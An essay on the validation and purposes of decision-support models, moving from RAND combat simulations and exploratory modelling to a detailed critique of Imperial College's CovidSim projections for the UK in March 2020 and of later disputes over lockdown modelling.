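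Records of past wars are of limited help in validating combat models. Hodges describes most of the data on combat as spotty, badly collected and of debatable relevance. Davis and Blumenthal (1991) add in *The Base of Sand Problem* that the outcomes of past battles bear no relation to the raw ratio of the two forces. A pattern appears only after correcting for terrain, preparation, training and organization, and it may be impossible to know how much these factors matter until the battle is over. A model that fits an old battle well can therefore still predict the next one poorly.

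Davis and Blumenthal thought that the Department of Defense cared far more about computer power and networks than about whether its models were right. Military organizations sometimes accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. Some war games used maps of large hexagons, each with average terrain, and officers "learned" from them that armies could not get through regions that were in fact passable. In 1989, when NATO was considering deep cuts, policymakers asked how few divisions it could safely keep, and the estimates ranged from 15 to 45. In November 1990, as the United States considered attacking Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most of the models in use dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive.

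These complaints go back to at least 1975, when the RAND analyst John Stockfisch called for a large transfer of talent from building models to collecting evidence, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017). The institute holds that no combat model has been shown to reproduce real battles. It specializes in historical research on combat, so it has an interest in saying this, but Davis and Blumenthal had no such interest and were nearly as harsh. Rigorous validation is still hard, according to *Evaluation Framework for Assessing Validation Methods on Modeling and Simulation Models*, a paper from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory.

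Analysts kept using the models partly because governments could not put off decisions such as which aircraft to buy, since buying none is also a decision. Officers had little experience with new weapons, and large field exercises were expensive. Hodges also gives the less flattering reason that models sell. Clients trusted a number more if it came from an elaborate computer program.

### Six uses for a bad model

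Hodges starts from a textbook definition of validation, which requires a model to represent its subject and to do so adequately for the purposes of the study. Many writers concentrate on representation, and one he cites concludes that validation cannot even be defined. Hodges focuses on purpose, much as philosophers later did under the name "adequacy for purpose". He lists six uses that make sense even if the model represents the world poorly, though each requires something different of the model.

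| Use | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | A program called DRIVE shows the Air Force where its broken and usable spare parts are | Read the right figures and summarize them correctly, or lead people to record better ones |
| Part of an automatic system | A traffic model turns readings from road sensors into signals for cars joining a freeway | Help the whole system work in real conditions |
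| *A fortiori* argument | A weapon that fails in an easy simulated battle will fail in a real one | Be wrong in a known direction |
| Aid to thinking | A planner looks through a program's suggestions for moving supplies in wartime | Produce plenty of good ideas for the money |
| Selling an idea | A spreadsheet shows the Navy that it could spend less on spare parts and more on transport | Make the idea and its benefits clear, with suitable warnings |
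| Training | A simulator for train drivers shows zebra stripes through the side windows | Produce the desired behaviour in trainees |

DRIVE also schedules repairs, using a model in which parts fail more predictably than they have in decades of records. Early results from an Air Force depot in Ogden, Utah, suggested that it scheduled repairs well anyway. The false model does no harm as long as somebody measures how the depot performs. Testing the schedule against the same model would be a mistake, because the simulated parts would fail in just the way the schedule was built for.

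The zebra stripes are there because simulated telegraph poles flickered at some speeds and distracted the trainees. The Army made a similar choice at its desert training centre, where visiting brigades fight a resident force that knows the ground and is extremely good at Soviet tactics. Such a strong opponent punishes mistakes, which is useful for training, but it makes the exercises less useful for research because a brigade may lose for reasons unrelated to its equipment or methods.

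### Thinking with a model

A combat model combines facts, guesses and convenient falsehoods, and running it shows what they imply together. Hodges observes that many of the implications are obvious, and that most of the surprising ones come from errors in the data or code, or from one arbitrary assumption. A few surprises remain, but even from these the analyst learns only about the assumptions. Hodges calls this "arithmetic, not science". The model provides an insight only if the analyst then learns something about the world.

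The assumptions are often more precise than anything people believe. Most officers would agree that troops move more slowly over difficult ground, but a program needs grades of difficulty and an exact speed for each. Thousands of tables of speeds would fit the officers' belief equally well, so Hodges asks only that the program not contradict the beliefs it is based on.

Even this can be hard to ensure, because reasonable rules can produce strange results in combination. In 1991 three RAND researchers, James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa, studied simple models in which one side withdraws once the odds against it pass a fixed limit. They found that tiny changes in some inputs could change the outcome drastically. If Blue retreats when outnumbered by more than three to one, for example, a thousand Blue soldiers will fight 2,999 opponents but retreat from 3,001, and the rest of the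 war may then go quite differently. Running the model again cannot show whether real combat is that erratic or whether the fixed limit misrepresents how commanders withdraw when heavily outnumbered.

If a model is only a source of ideas, we should compare it with other sources, and Hodges suggests his fifteen-year-old nephew. Researchers could prepare briefing charts with blanks where the model's numbers would go, have the nephew fill them in, and throw away every chart they could not plausibly explain. The nephew would produce more useless charts than a combat model, but he is much cheaper. Hodges thinks this is close to what combat modellers do, since they usually check whether the output looks reasonable and change the model if it doesn't.

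The joke applies to models whose makers adjust them until the results look right, but not to every untested model. In the lignin model, the measured flows could not balance without another exit from the chemical pathway, which suggested that the known pathway was missing one. Random numbers would not have shown that. A model's suggestions tend to be better than the nephew's when some of its parts come from measurement and nobody can adjust away an unwelcome result.

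Hodges is stricter about numbers than about ideas. A RAND manager told him that some decisions need an exact figure, such as how many weapons each side should give up in an arms treaty, and that using a model to produce a sensible figure does no harm if people won't otherwise accept it. Hodges objects that this hides the figure's real basis. His objection is sound, because negotiators who knew the figure rested on somebody's judgement could question that judgement.

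### Arguments that give everything away

An *a fortiori* argument ("all the more so") can justify a decision even when everyone knows the model is wrong. The analyst makes every doubtful assumption unfavourable to the preferred option and shows that this option still beats the alternatives.

Suppose that a town is considering a flood barrier that costs 40 million. Nobody knows how often the town will flood or how much damage a flood would do. The analyst, who favours the barrier, takes the lowest plausible chance of a flood, 1 per cent a year, and the lowest plausible damage, 400 million. On average the barrier then prevents 4 million of damage a year. The analyst counts only 30 years of benefits and discounts future savings by 5 per cent a year, so that a million saved in the last year counts as only about 230,000 today. The total is:

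4 × (1 − 1.05^(−30)) / 0.05 ≈ 4 × 15.4 ≈ 61 million

Even on these assumptions, the barrier is worth more than it costs, and it is worth still more if floods are more frequent or more destructive than assumed. The analyst therefore only needs to know that the true risk is at least 1 per cent.

Hodges divides such arguments into three claims that need separate support: the option wins under the stated conditions, those conditions are a limit on the real situation, and every departure from them helps the option. Calculation can establish only that the option wins. The argument for the barrier can therefore fail even though the sum is right:

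- **A limit may be wrong.** If the true risk is half a per cent, the barrier prevents only about 31 million of damage.
- **An assumption may push the wrong way.** The analyst might get the low damage figure by assuming shallow floods, which seems to count against the barrier. But a low barrier stops shallow floods and not deep ones. Deeper floods would do more damage, and the barrier might prevent none of it.
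- **Something important may be missing.** Maintenance at 1.5 million a year would add about 23 million to the cost and wipe out the gain. Or the town might have a cheaper way to prevent the same damage, in which case the argument shows only that the barrier is better than nothing.

When people can't agree on the limits, an analyst can ask what would have to be true for the options to be equally good. A text quoted in the Isegoria blog post *An ingenious analyst can often discover exciting and brilliant but "obvious" things* calls this break-even analysis and describes skill in the two methods as the main difference between professionals and amateurs. The barrier's break-even point is average flood damage of 2.6 million a year, equivalent to one flood causing 400 million in damage about every 150 years. People who know the river can then judge whether that assumption is too pessimistic.

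RAND analysts used such comparisons early on. The outline of RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* lists them alongside its studies of air defence and bases. In Hodges's example, the Air Force could try to predict which parts would fail and stock spares in advance, or it could build a supply system that responds quickly to whatever breaks. The standard models make failures more predictable than they are, which favours stocking in advance. If the responsive system does better even in these models, its advantage should be larger in reality.

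An Army researcher at RAND defended the combat simulation JANUS because it "limits the bullshit" of people promoting new weapons. In JANUS, weapons work as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident. A weapon that performs poorly under these conditions should do worse in battle, so analysts could use JANUS to reject weapons but not to recommend buying them.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because an easy simulated battle may also leave out some of the weapon's advantages. Davis and Blumenthal complain that models of whole campaigns omitted known but "soft" effects of air power, such as how it disrupts an enemy's movements and supplies. If JANUS left out similar effects of a new weapon, it would understate the weapon's performance in some ways while overstating it in others, and a poor result would prove little. Hodges warns that the direction in which a model differs from reality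 becomes harder to judge as the model grows. Even in the barrier calculation, which has only a handful of numbers, one of them could bias the result in the wrong direction.

### Many models instead of one

An *a fortiori* argument is often unavailable. If the chance of a flood could be as low as 0.3 per cent, for example, the barrier loses on assumptions unfavourable to it and wins on favourable ones. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes 1992) suggests how to use models in such cases.

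He begins with a fable about a combat simulation that was meant to include everything. The best experts design it, and it grows to several million lines of code. It takes so long to set up that the analysts can run only a few cases. When critics find unrealistic results, the programmers blame missing details and add more. Small changes to the inputs sometimes reverse the outcome. The project eventually collapses, and work on its successor begins at once.

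Bankes thinks that such projects fail because people who know they cannot predict a war still build models as if they could. Physicists can test a large program that simulates a wind tunnel, so its detail may be useful. If nobody can test a model, extra detail only makes it look realistic. Partial checks are worth making, but they don't make such a model predictive. He also observes that people use "valid" both to mean that a model has passed a test and to describe how good it is by degrees, and then treat a few partial checks as a pass.

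Bankes argues that if no single model is known to be right, there is no reason to use only one. In exploratory modelling, analysts run many plausible models and treat each run as an experiment on its assumptions, not as a forecast. They look for conclusions that hold in all the models, or for the cases that would decide between two options. They then use what they find to argue for a choice, possibly without mentioning a computer. Bankes compares the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work out an argument but isn't a reason to believe it.

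The table shows the results of exploring the town's decision in this way, with the same 30 years and 5 per cent. It includes another option, a small wall that costs 12 million and prevents half the damage. Each entry gives the net gain in millions, first from the barrier and then from the wall.

| Chance of a flood each year | 200 million of damage | 400 million of damage | 800 million of damage |
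|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | −31 / −7 | −22 / −3 | −3 / +6 |
| 0.6% | −22 / −3 | −3 / +6 | +34 / +25 |
| 1% | −9 / +3 | +21 / +19 | +83 / +49 |
| 2% | +21 / +19 | +83 / +49 | +206 / +111 |

The wall pays for itself in nine of the twelve cases and the barrier in six. The cases may not be equally likely, so the barrier doesn't necessarily have an even chance of paying for itself. The wall also never loses more than 7 million. But if the town wants to avoid a choice it will greatly regret, the barrier is better, because it leaves the town at most 31 million worse off than the best alternative, while the wall can leave it 95 million worse off. The town can't settle the choice from the table alone, but it can use the table to see what the disagreement is about.

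It also shows why analysts should vary doubtful assumptions together. Starting from a 1 per cent risk and 400 million of damage, lowering the risk to 0.6 per cent turns the barrier's gain into a loss of 3 million, and halving the damage turns it into a loss of 9 million. Doing both produces a loss of 22 million. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, recommend varying the uncertainties together to find out which conclusions still hold. They would also let analysts call a model "valid for exploratory analysis". A hurried reader may notice only the word "valid", so the label is useful only if it comes with the assumptions.

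The best and worst results in the table are at the corners, so an analyst could find the range by calculating only those two cases. But if a model has fixed limits for retreat, its worst case may be somewhere in the middle, and checking the extremes would miss it. Nobody can run every case of a large model, however. In 1957 Kahn and Mann counted 32,400 combinations in a very simple two-sided war, in which each side divided its money among planes, bombs and defences. They called running them all a rather useless task, partly because it would not improve the analyst's intuition. Faster computers can now run that many cases, but this does not solve the problem of intuition. Bankes recommends starting from the question, using small models to find which uncertainties could change the answer, and adding detail only to those parts.

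### From exploring to robust decisions

Bankes and his RAND colleagues Robert Lempert and Steven Popper later turned exploratory modelling into a procedure for choosing policies, called robust decision making, which they set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts run a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of scenarios and use statistical methods to find the conditions its failures have in common. They then change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures rather than the best plan for the most likely one. Kahn and Mann had similarly told analysts in 1957 to look for adequacy rather than optimality.

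In 2010 Lempert and David Groves published a study applying the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to an area east of Los Angeles. They tested the agency's plan in 450 scenarios. The plan became very expensive when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. Letting the agency revise its plan as conditions changed removed 72 per cent of the high-cost outcomes, and speeding up its recycling and groundwater storage projects as well raised that to more than 80 per cent.

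The work was part of an effort to bring such flexible plans into the agency's long-range planning, so it reached the people making the decision. The simulations cannot show what those people would have chosen without it. Removing 80 per cent of the bad scenarios also does not mean that the real chance of a costly shortage falls by 80 per cent, because the remaining scenarios could be the most likely ones. The three conditions are probably the more useful finding, because the agency can watch for them.

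### Other purposes

One list of modelling purposes, from researchers who simulate societies, distinguishes prediction, explanation, description, exploring a theory, illustration, analogy and learning within a group. Unlike Hodges's list, it includes purposes for which a model has to agree closely with evidence, and it leaves out the *a fortiori* argument. Both lists follow the rule that a model that serves one purpose must be justified separately for another.

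People often break this rule. In 1972, *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model of population, industry and resources to illustrate how delays could lead the world into collapse. The book said its curves were not exact predictions, but many readers took them as forecasts and critics attacked them as such. The book was partly to blame, because it also presented the model as useful to decision-makers without explaining how.

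McBurney lists twelve reasons for modelling, including play. He also points out that a model can bring people to one table, a function that many lists omit and that he calls "mensatic", from the Latin word for table. A campaign against malaria, for example, needs doctors, local officials, religious leaders, foreign donors and drug companies to coordinate, and a shared model gives them something definite to discuss.

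In Nan Province in northern Thailand, government foresters wanted to restore woodland where villagers grazed cattle. Dumrongrojwatthana and colleagues (2011) had the herders help design a simulation of the land. Some foresters had at first refused to meet the herders, but the two sides came to understand each other better and agreed on a joint field trial of new pasture. The model didn't have to be accurate for this to happen, and the trial could then test the pasture. Without such a test, people who use a model to reach agreement may all accept its mistakes.

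A model can also help people judge the modeller. McBurney describes investors who know that a new company's forecasts are worthless but still question its founders about them to find out how carefully the founders think. This seems reasonable for investors, who are choosing people as well as a plan, but it would be a poor way for an army to choose a tank.

### Is advice always a prediction?

Boschetti and Symons, in *Why the outputs of models should be interpreted as predictions*, think that modellers claim purposes other than prediction to escape responsibility. To choose a plan, people must expect it to turn out better than the alternatives, so any model output they use to choose works as a prediction, whatever the modeller calls it. Boschetti and Symons count inexact expectations as predictions too. For example, we don't know what the temperature in Darwin will be on a given day next summer,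 but we know it will be too warm for a winter coat.

Advice based on exploratory modelling involves prediction even if, as Bankes could reply, each run shows only what follows if certain assumptions hold. If the town builds the barrier after studying the table, it is acting on the belief that floods would otherwise cost it more than about 2.6 million a year, or at least that this is likely enough to be worth insuring against. Choosing the rows also involves a prediction. An analyst who starts the table at 0.3 per cent has judged a risk of 0.1 per cent too implausible to include.

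The objection goes too far when the model is used only to suggest ideas. If a simulation gives a planner an idea, and a field trial shows that the idea works, the decision rests on the trial, so the simulation has affected the decision without serving as a prediction. An *a fortiori* argument does need a prediction, but a modest one. The analyst predicts only that the risk will be at least 1 per cent, which is easier to support than a prediction of exactly 1 per cent.

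Boschetti and Symons apply their argument to learning as well, since "it is pointless to learn from a mistaken teacher". A pilot who trains on an inaccurate flight simulator will not learn to fly a real aircraft. Hodges's zebra stripes qualify this claim, because the train simulator teaches better when it shows an inaccurate view from the side windows. It presumably still has to reproduce accurately how the train responds to its brakes.

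Davis and Blumenthal also argue that anyone who distrusts a model's forecasts should distrust its explanations of the past even more, because many different histories could have led to the same present. Combat is a partial exception. After a battle, historians may know how well each side was trained and prepared, which nobody knew beforehand, so Davis and Blumenthal find some models more useful for describing battles than for predicting them. The warning still applies if an analyst infers the quality of the troops from the result, because almost any model can explain a defeat when its user can decide afterwards that the losers were badly trained.

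They would rather ask whether models predict better than people do. They knew of only one study comparing the two, and in it statistical methods did better on average than experts. That result is a reason to consider simple statistical models, but we can infer little from it about a combat simulation with thousands of untested assumptions.

Their demand for responsibility seems right even where their definition is too broad. An analyst who recommends the barrier should say that the advice depends on the belief that floods would cost the town more than 2.6 million a year on average. Someone else can then check that belief against insurance claims and old river records without running the model.

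## The CovidSim epidemic model: advice to governments in March 2020

By March 2020 the coronavirus was spreading in Britain, and ministers had to choose a response before anyone had good data on the virus. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London had only days to advise them, whereas RAND's analysts could spend months studying a possible war. On 16 March, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) published *Report 9*, which used a simulation to compare possible responses in Great Britain and the United States. The same day, the British government advised people to keep their distance from one another, and a week later it imposed a lockdown. The simulation program later became public as CovidSim.

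### How simulated people caught the virus

The program fills a map of the country with simulated people. Their ages and household sizes come from census data, and the sizes of their schools and workplaces and the distances they commute come from other statistics. People meet at home, at school, at work and in the wider community, where they are more likely to meet someone who lives nearby. When an infectious person meets someone who can still catch the virus, it may spread. About a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere.

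Simulated people who fall ill do so about five days after catching the virus, and they become infectious twelve hours before their symptoms start. If nobody changes their behaviour, each case infects 2.4 others on average, a number that epidemiologists call R0. Some people infect many others, but most infect hardly anyone. Those who recover are immune, at least for a while. Of every 1,000 people who catch the virus, 44 go to hospital, 13 of them need critical care, and 9 people die. Ferguson and colleagues based R0 on the early spread in Wuhan and the severity mainly on Chinese cases.

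Public health measures change how often people meet. For example, the team assumed that 70 per cent of people with symptoms would isolate for a week if told to, and would cut their contacts outside the household by 75 per cent. It also assumed that general social distancing would cut contacts by a quarter at work and by three-quarters in the wider community, but increase contacts at home by a quarter. Nobody had tried such measures in Britain on this scale, so these figures were partly guesses.

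Imperial's modellers originally built the program to plan for pandemic influenza. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) points out that reusing it required a separate argument that it suited the new disease. Some of its settings came from influenza. The team had doubled the school contact rate so that simulated children would catch flu as often as real children had in past pandemics, and kept that rate for the coronavirus.

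### What the simulation projected

Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies. *Mitigation* slows the epidemic but lets it continue until enough people are immune. *Suppression* aims to make each case infect fewer than one other person, so that the epidemic shrinks. These are their main results for Great Britain, where hospitals could provide about 5,000 critical care beds in an emergency:

| Plan | Deaths if R0 is 2.2 | Deaths if R0 is 2.4 | Critical care beds needed at the peak (R0 of 2.4) |
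|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 460,000 | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Best mitigation plan: isolate cases, quarantine their households, distance the over-70s | 238,000 | 258,000 | 61,000 |
| Suppression: isolate cases, quarantine their households, distance everyone | 61,000 | 87,000 | 11,000 |
| Suppression as above, and close schools and most universities | 10,000 | 13,000 | 1,800 |

The mitigation measures last three months, or four for the over-70s. The suppression plans cover two years, during which the government starts general distancing (and any closures) when more than 100 new coronavirus patients enter intensive care in a week, and stops when the weekly number falls to 25. With all the measures in the last row, distancing is in force about three-quarters of the time.

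The team projected 2.2 million deaths in the United States with no action and 1.1 to 1.2 million with the best mitigation plan. They concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". They also warned that it might have to continue until a vaccine arrived, possibly in 18 months or more, and that nobody knew whether it would work for that long.

### Which result did the decision need?

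The important result was that mitigation would overwhelm the hospitals. Simple arithmetic gives roughly the same result. An epidemic stops growing on its own once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune. If R0 is 2.4, that is 58 per cent, or about 38 million of the 65 million people in Great Britain. About 1.3 per cent of them, or 500,000 patients, would need critical care. Each would occupy a bed for ten days, so the 5,000 beds available could take 500 new patients a day. Treating all the patients would take 1,000 days, even with every bed always full. If they arrived within three or four months, they would need roughly ten times as many beds as there were.

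This leaves out the benefit of protecting old people, but it comes close to the simulation's answer of about twelve times. The text of the report gives at least eight times, on its more optimistic assumption about critical care. The conclusion would hold despite large errors. The team estimated that between 0.4 and 1.4 per cent of infected people die. If the true share had been 0.4 per cent, and the need for critical care had been proportionally lower, the best mitigation plan would still have required about 27,000 beds.

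Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had reached this conclusion only in the last few days. Evidence from Italy and Britain had doubled their estimate of the demand for critical care, and the health service had become more certain of how many beds it could provide. The new conclusion came from these two inputs, not from simulating millions of commuters.

The detailed simulation was more useful for comparing packages of measures, such as whether quarantining households would add much to isolating the sick. Such comparisons are hard to work out by hand. But ministers mainly needed to know that mitigation would fail, that suppression was possible, and whether its benefits would outweigh its harms. They did not need to know whether inaction would kill 510,000 people or 350,000. The best evidence that suppression was possible was that China and South Korea had done it.

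Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020), at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, tested similar measures with a differently built model in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*. They projected about 350,000 deaths without action, fewer than the Imperial group had, but they too found that milder measures would not keep intensive care within its capacity. This agreement is a useful check on the structure of the Imperial model, but a weaker check on its assumptions about the severity of the disease, because both groups had to rely on early estimates.

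### Running the program again

Imperial did not release the program at first. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) reports that Ferguson said it was "all in my head, completely undocumented", and that software engineers called a tidied version "a buggy mess". A programming error could have made the projections wrong even if the epidemiology was sound.

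Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge ran the released version independently, and CODECHECK (2020), a service he had helped to found, published the certificate in May. His output was identical to Ferguson's from the same version, and most of his numbers were within 5 per cent of those in the original report. His check shows that the results follow from the assumptions, but he did not review the epidemiology, so it does not show whether the assumptions were right.

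Rice, Wynne and two colleagues in Edinburgh (2020) went further in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* and compared the program's results with what had happened since. They first averaged ten runs of each mitigation plan and got essentially the same results as the original report. They then simulated three months of strict measures from late March. The runs matched actual deaths best with an R0 between 3.0 and 3.5, well above the highest value Ferguson's team had tried. The epidemic must also have started earlier than the team had assumed.

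Rice and colleagues acknowledge that other changes to the settings might have fitted the deaths equally well. In a 2023 statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a modeller who had advised the government estimated that the epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, and considered this within the range that Report 9 had explored. If the epidemic did spread faster than the team assumed, hospitals would have filled sooner. That error would strengthen the case against mitigation, but it would also mean that suppression was harder than it looked.

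The Edinburgh group also explained why, in the original report, adding school and university closures to the best mitigation plan *raises* deaths from 258,000 to 363,000. The closures hold back the first wave, so fewer young people become immune. When the measures end, the virus is still circulating and reaches old people who are no longer protected.

This result depends heavily on the plan ending after a few months with no vaccine. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, nine months after the report, and a measure that postpones a death until a vaccine arrives may prevent it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre worried that people would take the finding out of context and apply it to the wave then under way, in which universities appeared to be hot spots. The result also depends on the high rate of school contacts taken from the influenza model.

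### How far small errors spread

In 2021 a team of computational scientists measured how much CovidSim's death counts depended on uncertain inputs. The program has 940 inputs, but many, such as the vaccination settings, have no effect in a coronavirus run. The team used trial runs and advice from Imperial to find 19 that mattered. They gave each a plausible range instead of a single value, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression plans.

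The report had projected 8,700 deaths for the stricter plan. The average over the 3,000 runs was nearly twice that, and a few runs gave five or six times the report's figure. One measure of relative uncertainty is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio averaged about 0.2 for the inputs. For the deaths it was 0.6 under the stricter plan and 0.4 under the looser one, so the program tripled the relative uncertainty under the first plan and doubled it under the second.

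Three inputs caused half to two-thirds of the variation: how long people carry the virus before they become infectious, how well social distancing works, and how soon the sick isolate. The last two depend on how people behave. Even with this variation, the runs did not match the real death counts well, partly because the simulated epidemic started too slowly. The team noted that the Imperial modellers had never claimed the runs would match those counts.

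These problems are serious for anyone who used the table to predict deaths under suppression, but they matter much less for the no-action figure. Under suppression, each case infects about one other person, so a small change in that number decides whether the epidemic shrinks or grows. With no action, the virus runs out of people to infect, so the same change has less effect on total deaths. In the original report, raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases deaths with no action by a third, from 410,000 to 550,000, but more than doubles them under the strictest suppression plan, from 5,600 to 12,000.

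### A projection that stops itself from coming true

The projection of 510,000 deaths in Britain assumed that neither the government nor the public would do anything about the epidemic, which Ferguson and colleagues themselves called unlikely. People did act, so nobody could observe the projected outcome. The far lower death toll in 2020 therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the projection, though some critics took it as proof that the model had failed. Similarly, *Modelling intensive care unit capacity under different epidemiological scenarios*, which used another model for three European countries, found that none of them followed the scenario without measures, because all three took measures.

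The report projected 510,000 British deaths over the whole epidemic, and gave the second week of April as the time when critical care might first run out of beds. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, an article critical of lockdowns, carelessly misreported the projection as 510,000 deaths "by mid-April".

Researchers can test the figures behind the no-action projection by measuring how many infected people die, how many need a hospital bed and how fast cases grow before anyone reacts. If those figures are accurate, the projection is credible even though nobody will ever see the scenario it describes.

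The publication of a projection can itself help to prevent the outcome. Philippe van Basshuysen, Lucie White and two colleagues argued in 2021 that Report 9 may have done this in three ways, by influencing other scientific advisers, government policy and the choices of individuals. Economists call such effects performativity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500,000 people will die if nobody hears a forecast, and that people react to a forecast of *D* deaths by taking precautions that save 0.6*D* lives. The number who die is then:

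deaths = 500,000 − 0.6*D*

A forecast of 500,000 deaths leads to 200,000 and looks far too high, while a forecast of 200,000 leads to 380,000 and looks too low. Only a forecast of 312,500 comes true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast often exists, but a forecaster has to know how people will react in order to find it. Nobody knew that in March 2020, which is a good reason for publishing conditional projections instead.

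Van Basshuysen and his colleagues suggest that an epidemic model can also succeed by changing the course of the epidemic. That may benefit public health, but it isn't evidence that the model is right, since a false alarm can keep people at home too.

### Adequate for what?

The philosopher Wendy Parker has proposed that we judge a model by its adequacy for purpose, rather than by the more traditional standard of how accurately and completely it represents its target. She argues in a 2020 paper that a model must suit its target, its purpose, its users, the way they use it and the circumstances they are in. A very accurate weather model is inadequate for tomorrow's forecast if it takes a week to run, and a crude model can be adequate if its errors don't affect the answer its users need.

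In March 2020 the model's users were scientific advisers and ministers who had a few days to make decisions. The simulation was adequate for judging whether mitigation would keep patients within hospital capacity, because it gave an answer in time, and the answer would have been the same if the demand for beds had been several times lower. This reasoning was much like the *a fortiori* arguments at RAND. The simulation was inadequate for predicting deaths under suppression, as the later checks showed. It was doubtful for deciding whether to close schools, because the team had to assume that children passed on the virus as much as adults did. It could not predict when the virus would reach a particular town, since Rice and colleagues found that the timing of a local outbreak varied by months between runs, while that of a national epidemic varied by only days.

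CovidSim had another weakness if we consider its users, as Parker does. A program that exists mainly in one person's head may serve that person well, but ministers also needed other experts to be able to check it, and in March they could not. On its page for the report, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), the government called it the best assessment at the time and warned that it had not been peer-reviewed.

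### Value judgements inside the model

Philosophers have long argued that the evidence we need before accepting a claim depends on what happens if we are wrong. They call the risk of such an error inductive risk. Someone who wrongly declares a drug safe may kill patients, so we demand strong evidence of safety. Stephanie Harvard and Eric Winsberg argue that modellers face a further risk, which they call representational risk. Many of a modeller's choices, such as what to include and how finely to divide it, are about how to represent something. These choices can be inadequate for the purpose at hand, even though they are not claims that could be true or false. Deciding which purposes matter most and which failures would be worst requires value judgements.

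Report 9 contains several such choices. Its tables count coronavirus deaths and hospital beds, but not lost schooling, lost income, loneliness or deaths from other diseases. The report openly states that it does not consider the ethical or economic implications. Yet the strictest plan looks best in the tables, since the model contains almost nothing that could count against it. The team also chose "largely conservative (i.e. pessimistic)" assumptions about how well each measure would work, which is sensible if the worst mistake is to do too little. Someone more worried about harsh restrictions might have chosen differently.

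The step from the tables to "the only viable strategy" needs another judgement, that letting hospitals overflow many times over would be unacceptable whatever harm the alternative did. Most people in Britain probably agreed, but a simulation could not have established this. Modellers cannot avoid value judgements, and Winsberg and Harvard do not conclude that they should try. In work with two colleagues on a vaccination model, they called for members of the public to help make these judgements. This would have been difficult with a deadline of days, but quite feasible in the months that followed, when modellers could also have added a column for the days of school lost under each plan.

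### Were governments entitled to act?

Winsberg was also one of the sharpest critics of what governments did with the models. In a 2020 paper, he, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant argued that leaders had violated their epistemic duties by acting without good enough grounds. Lockdowns restrict basic liberties, so the burden of justification lies with those who impose them. Leaders needed good evidence that the danger was grave, that a lockdown would greatly reduce it, and that the benefits would exceed the harm. The three philosophers argued that the data on how many infected people died were too poor to provide this evidence, as were the projections that relied on those data. They accepted that a lockdown could be justified in principle.

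Van Basshuysen and White replied in 2021 that the factual claims in this argument were not well enough supported: that the projections were inadequate, that epidemiologists were biased, that there was too little evidence that lockdowns worked, and that lockdowns did more harm than good. They concluded that whether lockdowns were justified was still an open question. Winsberg and his co-authors answered that this reply attacked a straw man.

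The two sides disagree partly about who bears the burden of proof. If governments must justify a lockdown, showing that the case against it is weak is not enough. But the burden is less one-sided than Winsberg and his colleagues suggest, because waiting for better data was also a decision. If infections double every four days, a two-week delay means about eleven times as many infections. The most important claim, that hospitals would overflow, did not depend on a precise death rate.

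Their criticism is stronger against keeping restrictions than against starting them. A government that shuts a country for three weeks on thin evidence can use the time to measure how many people have had the virus and to find out which measures work and what harm they do. Urgency therefore becomes a weaker excuse for acting on little evidence the longer the restrictions last.

### The 23,000 deaths

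The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) partly supports both sides. The Inquiry rejected the view that the lockdown of 23 March was wrong. But it also found that none of the UK's four governments had a strategy for ending the lockdown, and that they had not examined its effects on education, jobs and vulnerable people seriously enough. In its best-known finding, the Inquiry wrote that "modelling shows" about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48 per cent, if the lockdown had started a week earlier.

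Journalists and doctors' representatives widely repeated the figure of 23,000 deaths. Ireland (2025), in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, reported it for the British Medical Association as a plain finding. UnHerd (2025), however, accused the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reported that the figure came from modelling by Ferguson's team, and that the professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson had complained that the Inquiry presented speculation as settled historical fact.

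The Inquiry worded the finding in different ways. Its executive summary stated that modelling "has established" the reduction, a stronger claim than "shows", while Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted the milder "the evidence suggests". The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the use of official statistics, wrote to the Inquiry that the executive summary conveyed too much certainty. Connah replied for the Inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the regulator had not questioned its conclusions, and he attributed the wording to an effort to condense an 800-page report.

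The regulator was right about the word. Modellers working after the event know much more than Ferguson's team did in March 2020, because they can fit their model to the deaths that followed. But nobody can observe an England that locked down on 16 March, so the number still depends on assumptions about what people would have done. As a rough calculation, if first-wave deaths are proportional to the number of infections when the lockdown begins, and infections double every four days, then starting a week earlier prevents 70 per cent of the deaths. A reduction of 48 per cent corresponds to a doubling time of more than seven days. The lower figure makes sense if many people were already staying at home in the week before the lockdown, because an earlier order would then have added less.

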